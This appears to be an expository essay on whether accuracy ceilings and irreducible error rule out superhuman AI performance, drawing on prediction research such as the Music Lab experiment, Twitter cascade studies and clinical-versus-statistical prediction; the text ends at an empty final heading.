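# Are there tasks where superhuman AI performance is impossible in principle?

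## What a ceiling on accuracy is, and what would count as superhuman

An AI system performs a task at a superhuman level when it does the task better than people do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists as examples Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists. Machines keep overtaking people at one task after another, but there may be tasks at which nothing, however intelligent, could do better than people already do.

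Prediction tasks are the ones most suspected of having a ceiling, because on some of them accuracy rises to a modest level and stays there whichever method researchers try. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 facts about American children and their families when the children were 15, such as school suspensions, health and household income. They used more than 15,000 variables recorded up to age nine in a long-running study of children born around 2000, and trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. The median R² was 0.03. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. For the median outcome, the models improved R² by 0.01 over a regression on a single variable.

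*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) gives two possible explanations for a plateau in accuracy. The data and methods may not be good enough yet, or the outcome may be partly unpredictable, more like a die roll than the return of a comet. The scores can look identical either way, so a plateau alone doesn't show that a far more capable machine would hit the same limit. Neither explanation tells us how well people do at the same task, which we also need to know before calling a machine superhuman.

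### The best possible predictor

Suppose a predictor has to predict an outcome Y from certain facts X about each case (its information set). It can't distinguish two cases with the same X, so it must make the same prediction for both. If their outcomes differ, it will be wrong about at least one of them, however well it reasons. If predictions are scored by squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among all cases that share that X, written E[Y|X]. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) defines the general version, the Bayes predictor, which for each X makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss under whatever scoring rule applies. The Bayes predictor's score is the ceiling for that information set.

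Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, use a standard identity to split the expected squared error of any prediction rule f into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(f(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

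To derive this, write Y − f(X) as (Y − E[Y|X]) plus (E[Y|X] − f(X)), square it, and take the average. The cross term vanishes because, among cases with the same X, the deviations of Y from its mean average to zero. The two remaining terms are the spread of outcomes among cases with the same X, which does not depend on f, and the squared gap between f(X) and the mean outcome for that X, which better learning can reduce.

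The split holds for any f, whether it comes from a neural network or an experienced social worker. So the same ceiling applies to people and machines if they have the same information.

### A worked example

Take a railway with two lines. Half of all trains run inland and have a 0.7 chance of arriving on time. The other half run along the coast and have a 0.4 chance. A predictor who knows only the line should call every inland train on time and every coastal train late. That is right for 70% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 65% overall, and nothing that knows only the line can do better in the long run. (On a batch of 100 trains, ordinary luck could put the same predictor anywhere from about 56 to 74, so one good afternoon does not break a ceiling.)

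Now suppose someone notices that half of the coastal trains wait for a ferry. Those trains arrive on time with probability 0.1, and the other coastal trains with probability 0.7. The best predictor now predicts that the ferry trains will be late, which is right 90% of the time, and that all other trains will be on time, which is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%.

The trains run as they did before. The 0.4 was always an average of 0.1 and 0.7, and a predictor without the ferry timetable was, in the terms of *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017), implicitly averaging over the values of an unmeasured feature. Irreducible error therefore depends on the information available to the predictor, so the word "irreducible" is slightly misleading. Yan and Rahal (2025) stress in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome that is hard to predict from one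 set of features may be easy to predict from another.

More data of the same kind would not have added the extra ten points. Another century of records without a ferry column would let us estimate the 0.7 and the 0.4 more precisely, but the ceiling would stay at 65%. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the general rule that more cases reduce the error that comes from imperfect learning, while more features per case reduce, on average, the error that no learning can remove. Lundberg and colleagues stress that each new feature also multiplies the number of distinct kinds of case. A model may then have too few examples of each kind to learn from, so its accuracy can fall even when the ceiling rises.

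Researchers report such results in several units, and the same predictor can look quite different in each. Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no calls that are right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. R² compares a predictor's squared error with that of someone who always forecasts the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in the whole group (here 55%). AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, with ties counting half, so that 0.5 is guessing. For the trains, the best achievable scores are these:

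| Measure | Only the base rate known | Line known | Line and ferry known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Brier score | 0.248 | 0.225 | 0.180 |
| R² | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The Brier score of 0.225 is the irreducible error, the average of 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.6. Knowing the line leaves 91% of the original variance unexplained, so R² cannot exceed 0.09. Martin and colleagues also derive their ceiling as one minus the fraction of variance left unexplained. The same predictor has an R² of 0.09, which sounds like failure, and an accuracy of 65%, which sounds tolerable. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high. If only 5 trains in 100 were late, predicting that every train would be on time would be 95% accurate but explain none of the variation.

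Whether a predictor has reached its ceiling depends on the measure. Suppose an overconfident stationmaster knows only the line and states a 0.9 chance for inland trains and 0.2 for coastal ones. His yes-or-no calls and ranking match the best predictor's, so his accuracy and AUC are already as high as they can be. His Brier score is 0.265, of which 0.225 is irreducible and 0.04 is learning error. That is worse than the score from forecasting 55% for every train. A machine with the same information could not beat his accuracy, but it could improve on his Brier score by up to 0.04.

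### Noise, missing data and value disagreement

When better learning no longer improves a score, something else is limiting it. One possible limit is noise, meaning variation that no obtainable information would predict. The usual example is a coin toss, which for practical purposes nobody will ever call correctly more than half the time.

Missing data is information that would have improved the prediction but was measured badly or not at all. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili faces even odds on both, but a dictionary settles the meaning of the word. Cantrell and colleagues cite a comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government registry did, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Millions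 more registry entries of the same kind would not supply that information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) treats this as a separate category, uncertainty that only data from a different source can remove.

Value disagreement can limit accuracy even when the facts are complete. Two experienced teachers can read the same essay and overlook nothing, yet one passes it because the argument is original and the other fails it because the structure is a mess. If two thirds of teachers would pass the essay, the best possible predictor of a randomly chosen teacher's verdict is right two thirds of the time.

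Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, computes such ceilings for software that labels the emotion in a text, and concludes that at least about a third of one representative classifier's errors are irreducible. That ceiling holds only for the particular raters, their instructions and the list of emotions they could choose from. Raters also make mistakes, and counting those as genuine ambiguity puts the ceiling too low.

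In practice the causes occur together, and researchers cannot separate them from a score alone. They have to compare near-identical cases, or add information and see whether the score changes.

### Better than whom, by how much, and knowing what

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) notes that "superhuman" can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual human, or all of humanity together. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a well-known scale on which "competent" AI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" AI at the 90th and "virtuoso" AI at the 99th, while "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with trained people, preferably in teams and with simple automated tools. *From AGI to ASI* (2026),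 by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a higher bar for superintelligence, which should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

Some claims of superhuman performance have relied on weak human baselines. Researchers used to score programs that play Atari video games on a scale where random play was 0% and a human baseline was 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) pointed out that the baseline was a beginner's. A leading program reached a median of 200% on this scale, while the human world records had a median of about 4,400%.

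*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes similar problems in tests of language understanding. Systems answered every question, while people answered only a sample, which in one case was 3% of the test. On another task, the people whose scores set the human baseline earned $3.60 an hour.

A ceiling also limits the margin by which a machine can beat people. If people predict correctly for 62% of trains and the ceiling is 65%, that margin is at most three points. An insurer pricing a million policies might pay a great deal for three points, but a person making a single decision wouldn't notice them. An accuracy ceiling doesn't limit speed, so a system that matches people's accuracy in a thousandth of the time is still superhuman in speed.

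The comparison also depends on what information each side has. A machine with the ferry timetable will beat a clerk who knows only the line by 75% to 65%, even if it reasons no better. The extra accuracy is just as useful to a passenger, but the contest is an unfair test of whether the machine is more intelligent. Similarly, a clerk who can see the ferry from the window will beat any program that has only the line to go on, however capable it becomes, until somebody gives it the ferry times.

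### What "impossible" can mean, and where it applies

Someone who calls better prediction impossible may mean that it is impossible with the dataset at hand. This is often true and fairly easy to support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) examines an earlier contest to predict outcomes for children in the same American study, and argues that the low scores show only that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor. The contest did not show whether lives are inherently unpredictable.

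A stronger claim is that no data people could collect would be enough. Cost, privacy and time put some information out of reach. Lundberg and colleagues describe a girl whose father died after the last predictors had been recorded, and whose schooling then fell apart. But Yan and Rahal argue that nobody can ever establish that this ceiling has been reached, because nobody knows what future researchers will be able to measure. An AI system might also be able to collect data that people could not.

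The strongest claim is that no predictor could do better. Supporting it requires arguments about the world, such as arguments about chaotic systems or about forecasts that change what they predict. Genewein and colleagues list limits of this kind on any intelligence, drawn from physics, incomplete observation and the theory of computation. They concede that it is hard to tell from the list whether a particular capability is out of reach.

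Even the strongest of these claims doesn't by itself rule out superhuman performance. That also depends on the headroom, which is the distance between human performance and the ceiling. Superhuman performance is impossible only where the headroom is zero, however low the ceiling is. The ceiling for predicting a coin toss is 50%, and everyone already reaches it, so no machine can do better. In noughts and crosses the ceiling is flawless play, and two adults who know the game always draw. Replacing one of them with a machine, however intelligent, would still result in a draw. In the train example the ceiling is 65%. If passengers who know only the line predict 57% of arrivals correctly, a machine with the same information can do up to eight percentage points better, which would make it clearly superhuman even though it would still be wrong for about one train in three.

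## The view that humans are already near the ceiling on some tasks

AI has no room to outperform humans at noughts and crosses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it has almost none at some tasks with far higher stakes, as they explain in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue more broadly that AI will resemble electricity or the internet more than a new and more intelligent species.

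Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines easily beat people at chess because the human mind is slow and chess rewards fast sequential calculation. A person paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They argue that most work is different, and that where a real task does need superhuman speed, as controlling a nuclear reactor does, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. So they expect AI to "blow past human performance" at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many other areas, they think irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit".

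That is really two claims. One puts the ceiling low, and the other puts people just beneath it.

The essay uses "irreducible error" to mean noise. It illustrates the idea in another passage, which the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That uncertainty came from imprecise measurements, and better measurements removed it. By contrast, when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty mostly reflects how open the future is, and more observation probably won't reduce it much.

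### The two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor name two tasks, one of which is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at this, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. A machine that beat the average voter or a television pundit would therefore not refute their prediction. The tools must be simple because a team that could use the best AI forecaster could copy its answers, and then no machine would ever beat the team.

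They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They insist on the self-interest condition because people in tests of AI persuasion tend to have little to lose by being persuaded. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do unprompted. An AI could be very good at changing opinions that people lose nothing by changing, and that would not refute the prediction.

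They admit that neither prediction is quite precise, because they haven't decided how much to allow for poor calibration in forecasters (stating 90% for things that happen 70% of the time) and limited patience in persuaders. That decision could settle the question. The overconfident stationmaster in the train example ranked the trains perfectly, but his Brier score was still 0.04 worse than it needed to be. If they excuse poor calibration, a machine that closed that 0.04 gap would not count as having beaten him.

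### Skill and luck

The essay asserts that social outcomes are noisy but doesn't measure the noise. Much of the research measuring it comes from the sociologist Duncan Watts and his co-authors. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), Hofman, Sharma and Watts point out that human behaviour ranges from very regular to wildly unpredictable. A study of 50,000 mobile phone users found that in any given hour people were at their most-visited location 70% of the time, so always guessing that location gives 70% accuracy. Events like the 2008 financial crisis are at the unpredictable end. Elections and film revenues fall in between, and how hard they are to predict depends heavily on the details of the question, such as whether you are predicting a film's revenue a week or a year ahead.

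Hofman and colleagues then describe two imaginary worlds. In both, most songs and books have modest success and a few are enormously successful. In "skill world", some property of a song, perhaps one that is hard to measure, determines its success, so anyone who could measure it could predict success almost perfectly. In "luck world", the property hardly matters, and even a perfect predictor could do no better than forecast the average success for every song.

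A list of last year's hits would look the same whether or not chance decided which songs succeeded. To find out, we would have to run the year again and see whether the same songs won.

### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), usually known as the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website that offered 48 songs by bands almost nobody had heard of. About 14,000 people took part, most of whom came from a website popular with American teenagers. They could play a song, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it.

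One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else was randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 visitors, and every count started at zero. The songs were the same in every world and the crowds differed only by chance, so if quality drove popularity, much the same songs should have become hits in all eight.

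The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second time, the site listed the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group that saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else could happen. Watts wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came first in one world and fortieth in another.

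Some of that divergence is chance. A song averaged only about 20 downloads per world, so its share would have varied a bit between worlds even if nobody had looked at the counts. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues split the group without counts into random halves 1,000 times, each half about the size of a world, and measured how far a song's share differed between the halves. In both experiments, shares differed more between worlds than between halves, and they differed most in the second experiment, where the popularity signal was stronger. The comparison between experiments is rougher than the comparisons within each, because women made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts.

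### How an early accident grows

Watts calls the mechanism "cumulative advantage". When people tend to like what others like, a song that happens to be slightly ahead at the right moment gets further ahead, so tiny random differences can become enormous.

Pólya's urn, a standard mathematical model, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, start with one download each, and each new visitor downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first visitor is equally likely to pick either song. If they pick A, it has two of the three downloads, so the second visitor picks it with probability 2/3. If that visitor also picks A, the third does so with probability 3/4. The first visitor's random choice affects the probability of every later choice, even though the songs are equally good.

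After ten visitors, a 10–0 result for song A is exactly as likely as a 5–5 tie. If the visitors had ignored each other and tossed coins, the tie would have been 252 times as likely as the 10–0 result. In the long run, song A's share of the downloads is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even someone who knew everything about both songs could do no better than forecast 50%, and would miss by 25 percentage points on average.

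The forecast gets much easier once the process is under way. If A has taken 70 of the first 100 new downloads, its final share has about a 95% chance of falling between 60% and 78%. Martin and colleagues call this kind of forecast "peeking" and exclude it from their own work because it predicts future success from current success. The usual example is predicting a film's total revenue after its opening weekend. But peeking is common and accepted in geopolitical forecasting. By the time someone asks who will win an election, there are already candidates, polls and a campaign to look at. So a ceiling measured before the process starts, as in Music Lab, may be a good deal lower than the one an election forecaster faces.

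Quality had some effect in Music Lab, so real listeners are less suggestible than the urn's visitors, but popularity still influences them. A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), secretly reversed the popularity ranking of songs on a similar site with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Salganik and colleagues conjecture that professionals in the music and film business are so bad at picking hits because people in these markets copy one another. The results therefore don't simply add up existing tastes, and their predictability is limited "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The professionals may still be excellent judges of songs and audiences. Taken literally, the quoted claim goes beyond the experiment, which showed that knowing the songs and the general makeup of the audience isn't enough. A predictor who also knew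 when each visitor would arrive and what they would click on might do better. Nobody is likely to have that information about a real market, so for practical purposes the conjecture looks sound.

### How far a tweet will travel

Music Lab was small and artificial. Martin and colleagues, again including Watts, looked for the same kind of limit on Twitter, where they had abundant data. They took 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites and tried to predict how many times other users would retweet each one. They trained their models on the first three weeks of the month and made predictions for the last week.

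Information about the link in a tweet did little to help predict how many retweets the tweet would get. Models using the website, the subject and the link's past success had an R² well below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the sender, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets on the sender's recent tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on a subset of tweets with complete data. That average alone predicted almost as well as all the other features combined, from which Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation is luck.

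The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Their models identified an article's topic from the words in its title, but did not use the article's text and could not detect whether a joke was funny. Some of what looks like luck may reflect differences in content that the features were too crude to capture, and the researchers concede that better features might turn up.

Their second approach avoids this problem by simulating the whole process. They built an artificial network of 7 million users in which each person who receives a post passes it on to others with a fixed probability. The post's infectiousness is the average number of new people each person passes it to. Because the researchers set all of this themselves, they could start the same post from the same user 1,000 times and see how much the results varied by chance alone. They ran 8 billion simulations across all the combinations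 of users and posts.

When every post was equally infectious, a predictor who knew the sender and the infectiousness exactly could reach an R² of up to 0.93 at settings that resemble Twitter. When infectiousness averaged 0.2 and varied by 15% from post to post, that ceiling fell to 0.60, even though the predictor still knew each post's value exactly. Martin and colleagues think the ceiling drops because the more infectious posts produce bigger and more erratic cascades, which then make up most of the variation.

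Imperfect knowledge lowers the figure further. In one set of runs where all posts were equally infectious, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the predictor's estimate of infectiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

Nobody can observe the infectiousness of a real tweet, so the simulation can't establish whether Twitter's ceiling is nearer 0.9 or 0.6. Real sharing is also more complicated than the model. Hofman and colleagues, all three of whom worked on the Twitter study, wrote a year later that how to specify the theoretical limit for any given complex social system "remains open", except in some special cases.

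### From a low ceiling to a human one

These studies make a good case that the ceiling on some social predictions is low. They do not show that people have reached it, because they included no human predictions. Someone who judges a tweet by reading it might well score far below the ceiling, since content was almost useless to the models. In that case, a very simple program that uses the sender's past average could be superhuman at this task and still leave more than half the variation unexplained.

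A low ceiling implies Narayanan and Kapoor's view only if trained people already make nearly the best possible use of what they know, so that their learning error is close to zero. There must also be little useful information that a machine could get and they could not.

The essay's main argument for this view is that a forecaster with a month to think about an election doesn't need to think fast, so the slowness that makes humans lose at chess shouldn't matter. This seems right but incomplete, because speed also lets a forecaster gather more information. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), describes an AI forecaster that took five minutes to answer a question about the common cold and cited 212 sources. A human team could read as much, but hardly for every question on a long list. Human forecasters also have weaknesses other than slowness, as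 the essay already acknowledges in its caveat about calibration.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that biology does not fix human ability, because people extend it with tools, so they compare AI with a well-equipped team. This is a more demanding test, but it doesn't measure how far the team is below the ceiling. The AI Futures Project accepts that irreducible error sets a limit on some tasks, but sees "no reason to place this at the human level".

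Better evidence comes from *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), which Daniel Reeves wrote with Watts and two others. Reeves recalls in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) that the four were tired of the hype about prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. They compared these markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets won narrowly, with a typical error only about 3% smaller than the statistical models' for sport and 6% smaller for films, as Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026).

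This comparison does include people. Traders had money at stake and could use any information they liked, yet they barely beat a formula based on home advantage and each team's win-loss record. If much better predictions were possible, somebody would probably have made them and earned a lot of money. Reeves concludes that most of the predictions people care about are roughly as hard as predicting next month's weather.

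Alexander isn't persuaded, and he has a point about the choice of examples. Sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to even out the teams and keep games unpredictable, so that people will watch. Governments don't even out the sides in wars. Astral Codex Ten compares Brier scores, where 0 is perfect and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. In the sports data, the markets improved on that baseline by 0.04. On Metaculus, a forecasting website where most of the questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters improve on it by 0.13, which puts them at about 0.12. Some of that 0.12 is noise and some is human error, but the near-tie in football doesn't show how much is each.

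In AGI Friday, Reeves concedes that AI will become slightly superhuman at forecasting, and he limits his claim to the next couple of years, since "all bets are off for an actual superintelligence". He expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most other things. He compares taking comfort in AI's limits as a forecaster to no longer worrying about superintelligence because it can't beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck.

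The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that AI models have probably matched superforecasters, people with a proven record as the most accurate forecasters in tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the two to stay level.

The premise that humans are near the ceiling is much less well supported for persuasion. Noise is an odd explanation for a failure to persuade, since a woman who refuses to hand over her savings to a stranger isn't behaving at random. If there is a ceiling, it comes from people's resistance to being talked into things that hurt them. Finding it would mean measuring how often the best human persuaders succeed when the other person has a lot to lose, which an experiment with a £20 bonus can't do. Confidence tricksters do sometimes get people's savings, and apart from its general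 argument about speed, the essay gives no reason to think that a more skilful persuader couldn't get them twice as often.

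## The view that no known ceiling sits at the human level

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor mostly accept that some outcomes are noisy, but they object to placing people just below the ceiling. They make two separate arguments. The first is that there is probably room above the best humans, at forecasting as at most things. The second is that nobody can tell where the ceiling is, so no plateau in accuracy can show that an outcome is unpredictable. You can hold either view without the other. Ceilings might be measurable and turn out to be well above human performance, but if they are unknowable, nobody has grounds for saying that they are high.

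### Talent, records and evolution

The AI Futures Project argues that there is room to improve on the best human performance, and starts by denying that there is any single "human level". The most skilled person in a village of 100 will lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Better methods also raise performance. We can't be sure whether Mark McGwire was a better baseball player than Ty Cobb, but McGwire with steroids certainly outperformed Cobb without them. Given this history, declaring the current champion unbeatable would be like clocking the fastest human at 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing can move faster.

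Forecasting has a similar history. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it around 1985 and identified superforecasters, who outperformed the previous best forecasters. Around 2015, Metaculus developed better ways of weighting many people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting at the level of professional pundits if they had written in 1980, and at the level of individual superforecasters if they had written in 2010. It adds that humans did not evolve under pressure to get the lowest possible Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, so it would be odd if evolution had enabled them to reach it.

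These arguments are weaker than they look, because people also break records at tasks where skill makes no difference. If 100 villagers each guess 100 coin tosses, the best of them will get about 62 right. In a city of a million, the best will get about 74. The city's champion has no more skill than anyone else and will probably get about 50 next time. So a forecasting record is evidence of skill only if the record holder keeps winning.

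Even when the skill is real, gains must shrink near a ceiling. Suppose each generation of forecasters removes half of the avoidable error left by the last. Every generation would set a new record, forever, but after five generations only about 3% of the original avoidable error would remain. We would therefore see a long run of broken records whether forecasters were far below a ceiling or just beneath it.

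A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's essay raises the related objection that runners may take four seconds off the mile in one generation and two in the next without this ever becoming a runaway process. The commenter suggests that the essay should instead have shown that AI depends on something with a much higher limit than muscle or brain tissue, such as the number of transistors that fit in a building. A higher limit of this kind would help with tasks limited by the predictor's abilities, but not with predicting a coin toss, where the limit comes from the coin itself.

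The size of the gains is better evidence than the number of records, but it can also mislead. Small gains may mean only that people have exhausted one method. Pundits, for example, had presumably stopped improving long before anyone thought to score predictions and select the most accurate forecasters.

Whether people reach a ceiling depends on how hard it is to make the best use of the available information, so evolution doesn't settle the matter either. Adults play noughts and crosses perfectly because it is easy, even though evolution never selected for skill at it.

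The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that the room for improvement in forecasting may be small. In a footnote it admits that the limits "could be anywhere (including exactly where we are now)". It still argues that there are many cognitive skills and that most of their ceilings probably lie above the current human level. This is a sensible bet about skills in general, but it gives little information about any particular skill.

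### Why a plateau cannot prove that an outcome is unpredictable

In their argument about knowledge, Yan and Rahal split the gap between a prediction and the truth into four parts, which the railway example can illustrate.

Model error is another name for learning error. Measurement error in the outcome arises when the station log is wrong. If the clerk writes "on time" for trains that were nine minutes late, a forecaster who learns from the log will learn to predict what the clerk writes. Measurement error in the features covers missing data, such as data on the ferry connection. Residual noise is the error that would remain if the model, the log and the facts were all perfect.

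Better research can reduce every source of error except noise, but a score measures only the total error. Yan and Rahal conclude that we could say how predictable an outcome is only after removing all the other errors, and that we can never know we have removed them all. They point out that researchers have only recently become able to measure epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work) at scale. Others have begun to make predictions from essays that children wrote about themselves. Survey designers forty years ago could not have planned for either development.

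Like Hofman and colleagues, they stress that the details of the question matter. Asking whether a woman will have a child, instead of when, changes the amount of noise, so there is no single answer to whether lives are predictable.

If no score can reveal a ceiling, no score can rule out a ceiling just above it either. Yan and Rahal accept this, and say that the noise may be large and that some data may be impossible to collect. They write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", but their own argument shows only that this has not been ruled out. A supporter of this view can also explain away any failed prediction by saying that the right data were missing, so no result would count against it.

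Their definition of noise also sets a standard that no machine will meet, because it assumes a perfect choice of features from a possibly infinite collection. For superhuman performance, the ceiling that matters is the one for information an AI system could actually get. Researchers can sometimes learn about such a ceiling, as Salganik and colleagues did when they ran the same music market eight times.

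### Formulas against experts

Finding one predictor that beats people using the same facts is enough to show that they are below the ceiling, even if we don't know where the ceiling is. Psychologists and sociologists have been finding such predictors since the 1920s, and many are simple enough to apply by hand.

The psychologist Paul Meehl set out the problem in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a modern account of it. Meehl took questions with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and separated the facts from the method of combining them. The facts could include test scores, an interview or a nurse's impressions. He called it clinical prediction when an expert weighs the facts in their head, and statistical prediction when a fixed rule combines them.

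*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a typical early study. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of a formula that used an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both of those numbers, as well as more test scores, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form that covered details such as hobbies and the magazines at home. They also met each student in person. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

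About 20 such studies existed by 1954, and the formula had done at least as well as the experts in essentially all of them. The largest later count is by Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, who found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. As Grove and Meehl report, the count covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour:

| Result | Studies |
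|---|---|
| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Experts clearly better | 8 |

A clear win meant a difference at least as large as being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less. The experts' level of experience made little difference. The eight wins for the experts had no obvious feature in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the experts' extra information. Recht also cites a later review of 48 comparisons, in which formulas won 52%, tied 38% and lost 10%.

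Each clear win for a formula that used no extra facts is evidence that people were performing below the ceiling, because the formula can't exceed it. The ties are harder to interpret, because the formula and the people may both have reached the ceiling or may have fallen equally short of it.

### Why simple formulas win

A formula can beat human judges without carefully chosen weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with formulas that put each fact on a common scale, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results. Some formulas used weights fitted to past cases, some weighted every fact equally, and some used random weights that only had to count each fact in the right direction, so that a higher test score always helped an applicant. The table shows the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0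 means no relation and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Human judges | Formula imitating each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students predicting other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
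| Oregon admissions committee predicting later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The last row is a little unfair to the committee. It covers only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted, so we can't see how the people it turned away would have done. The two rows about grades don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

The formulas that imitate each judge show most clearly where the judges go wrong. A researcher estimates how much weight a judge seems to give each fact, then applies those same weights to every case. Although the formula uses only the judge's own weights, it usually predicts better than the judge, as it did for 26 of the 29 psychologists in the first row.

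The main reason is consistency. Suppose a judge's ratings are the sum of a fixed policy and random noise caused by tiredness, mood or the previous file. If the noise varies as much as the policy does, it divides the correlation with the outcome by the square root of two. A policy that correlates 0.50 with the outcome then produces ratings that correlate only 0.35, close to the Illinois students' result. All of this noise is learning error, because two identical files have the same best prediction, and a judge who rates them differently must have missed it at least once.

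Judges also choose poor weights. The random formulas did about as well as those that copied the judges, so the judges' weights seem to have reflected little knowledge beyond whether each fact should raise or lower the prediction. Exact weights matter little. If two facts are unrelated, a formula that counts the first one double gives results that correlate at 0.80 with those of a formula that counts the second one double. Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four rows, because fitted weights are unstable unless there are about 15 or 20 past cases for each fact.

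The experts are still useful. Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, noted features of each one and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients survived, but the features they had noted did predict survival when a statistical model combined them.

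Recht's more general explanation is that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, statistical rules win "almost by definition", because the Bayes predictor is itself a statistical rule. This guarantees that some rule will do at least as well as any expert with the same facts, but not that anyone will find that rule, much less that random weights will beat a group of students. So the results are still evidence about human judgement as well as about the scoring.

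### Objections to the evidence

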